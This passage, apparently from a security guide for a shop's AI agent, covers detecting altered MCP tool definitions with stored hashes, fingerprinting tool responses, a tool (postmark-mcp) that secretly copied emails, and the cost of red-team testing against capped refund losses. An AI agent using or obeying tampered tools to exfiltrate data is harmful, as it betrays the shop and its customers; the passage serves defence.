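MCP clients don't warn users when a tool definition is edited, as *MCP-38* (2026) also notes. The shop can therefore have its harness store a hash, a short code computed from the text, for every approved definition. If a definition's current hash differs from the stored one, the harness blocks the tool until someone has reviewed it. Bharti recommends hashes for registry descriptions too, along with periodic checks of all servers.

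A hash of a tool's definition won't reveal a change in its code, as *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, 2026) also points out. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses over eleven weeks even though the researchers had kept the version numbers the same. When the owner approves a tool, the paper's system saves the tool's responses to test inputs and compares them with later ones. This would catch a parcel tool that began to return different text, but not one that returned the right answer while secretly copying data, as postmark-mcp did with emails.

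### What testing costs

Most of the cost of testing is skilled labour. Suppose, using invented prices, that the shop pays an expert $10,000 to devise adaptive attacks and spends $360 to run 1,500 attacks and 300 ordinary tasks at 20 cents each. A full test every month would cost about $124,000 a year. Running a full test in two of those months and only the saved tests in the other ten would cost about $24,000.

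Even that may be too much for this agent. With the restrictions in place, the script could obtain at most $500 a day in refunds, so if staff review refunds every morning, an attack could cost the shop about $500 before staff notice. The shop could reasonably run the script and the saved attacks after each change, and hire an expert only if it wants to give the agent a power whose damage the shop can't cap, such as access to every customer's record.
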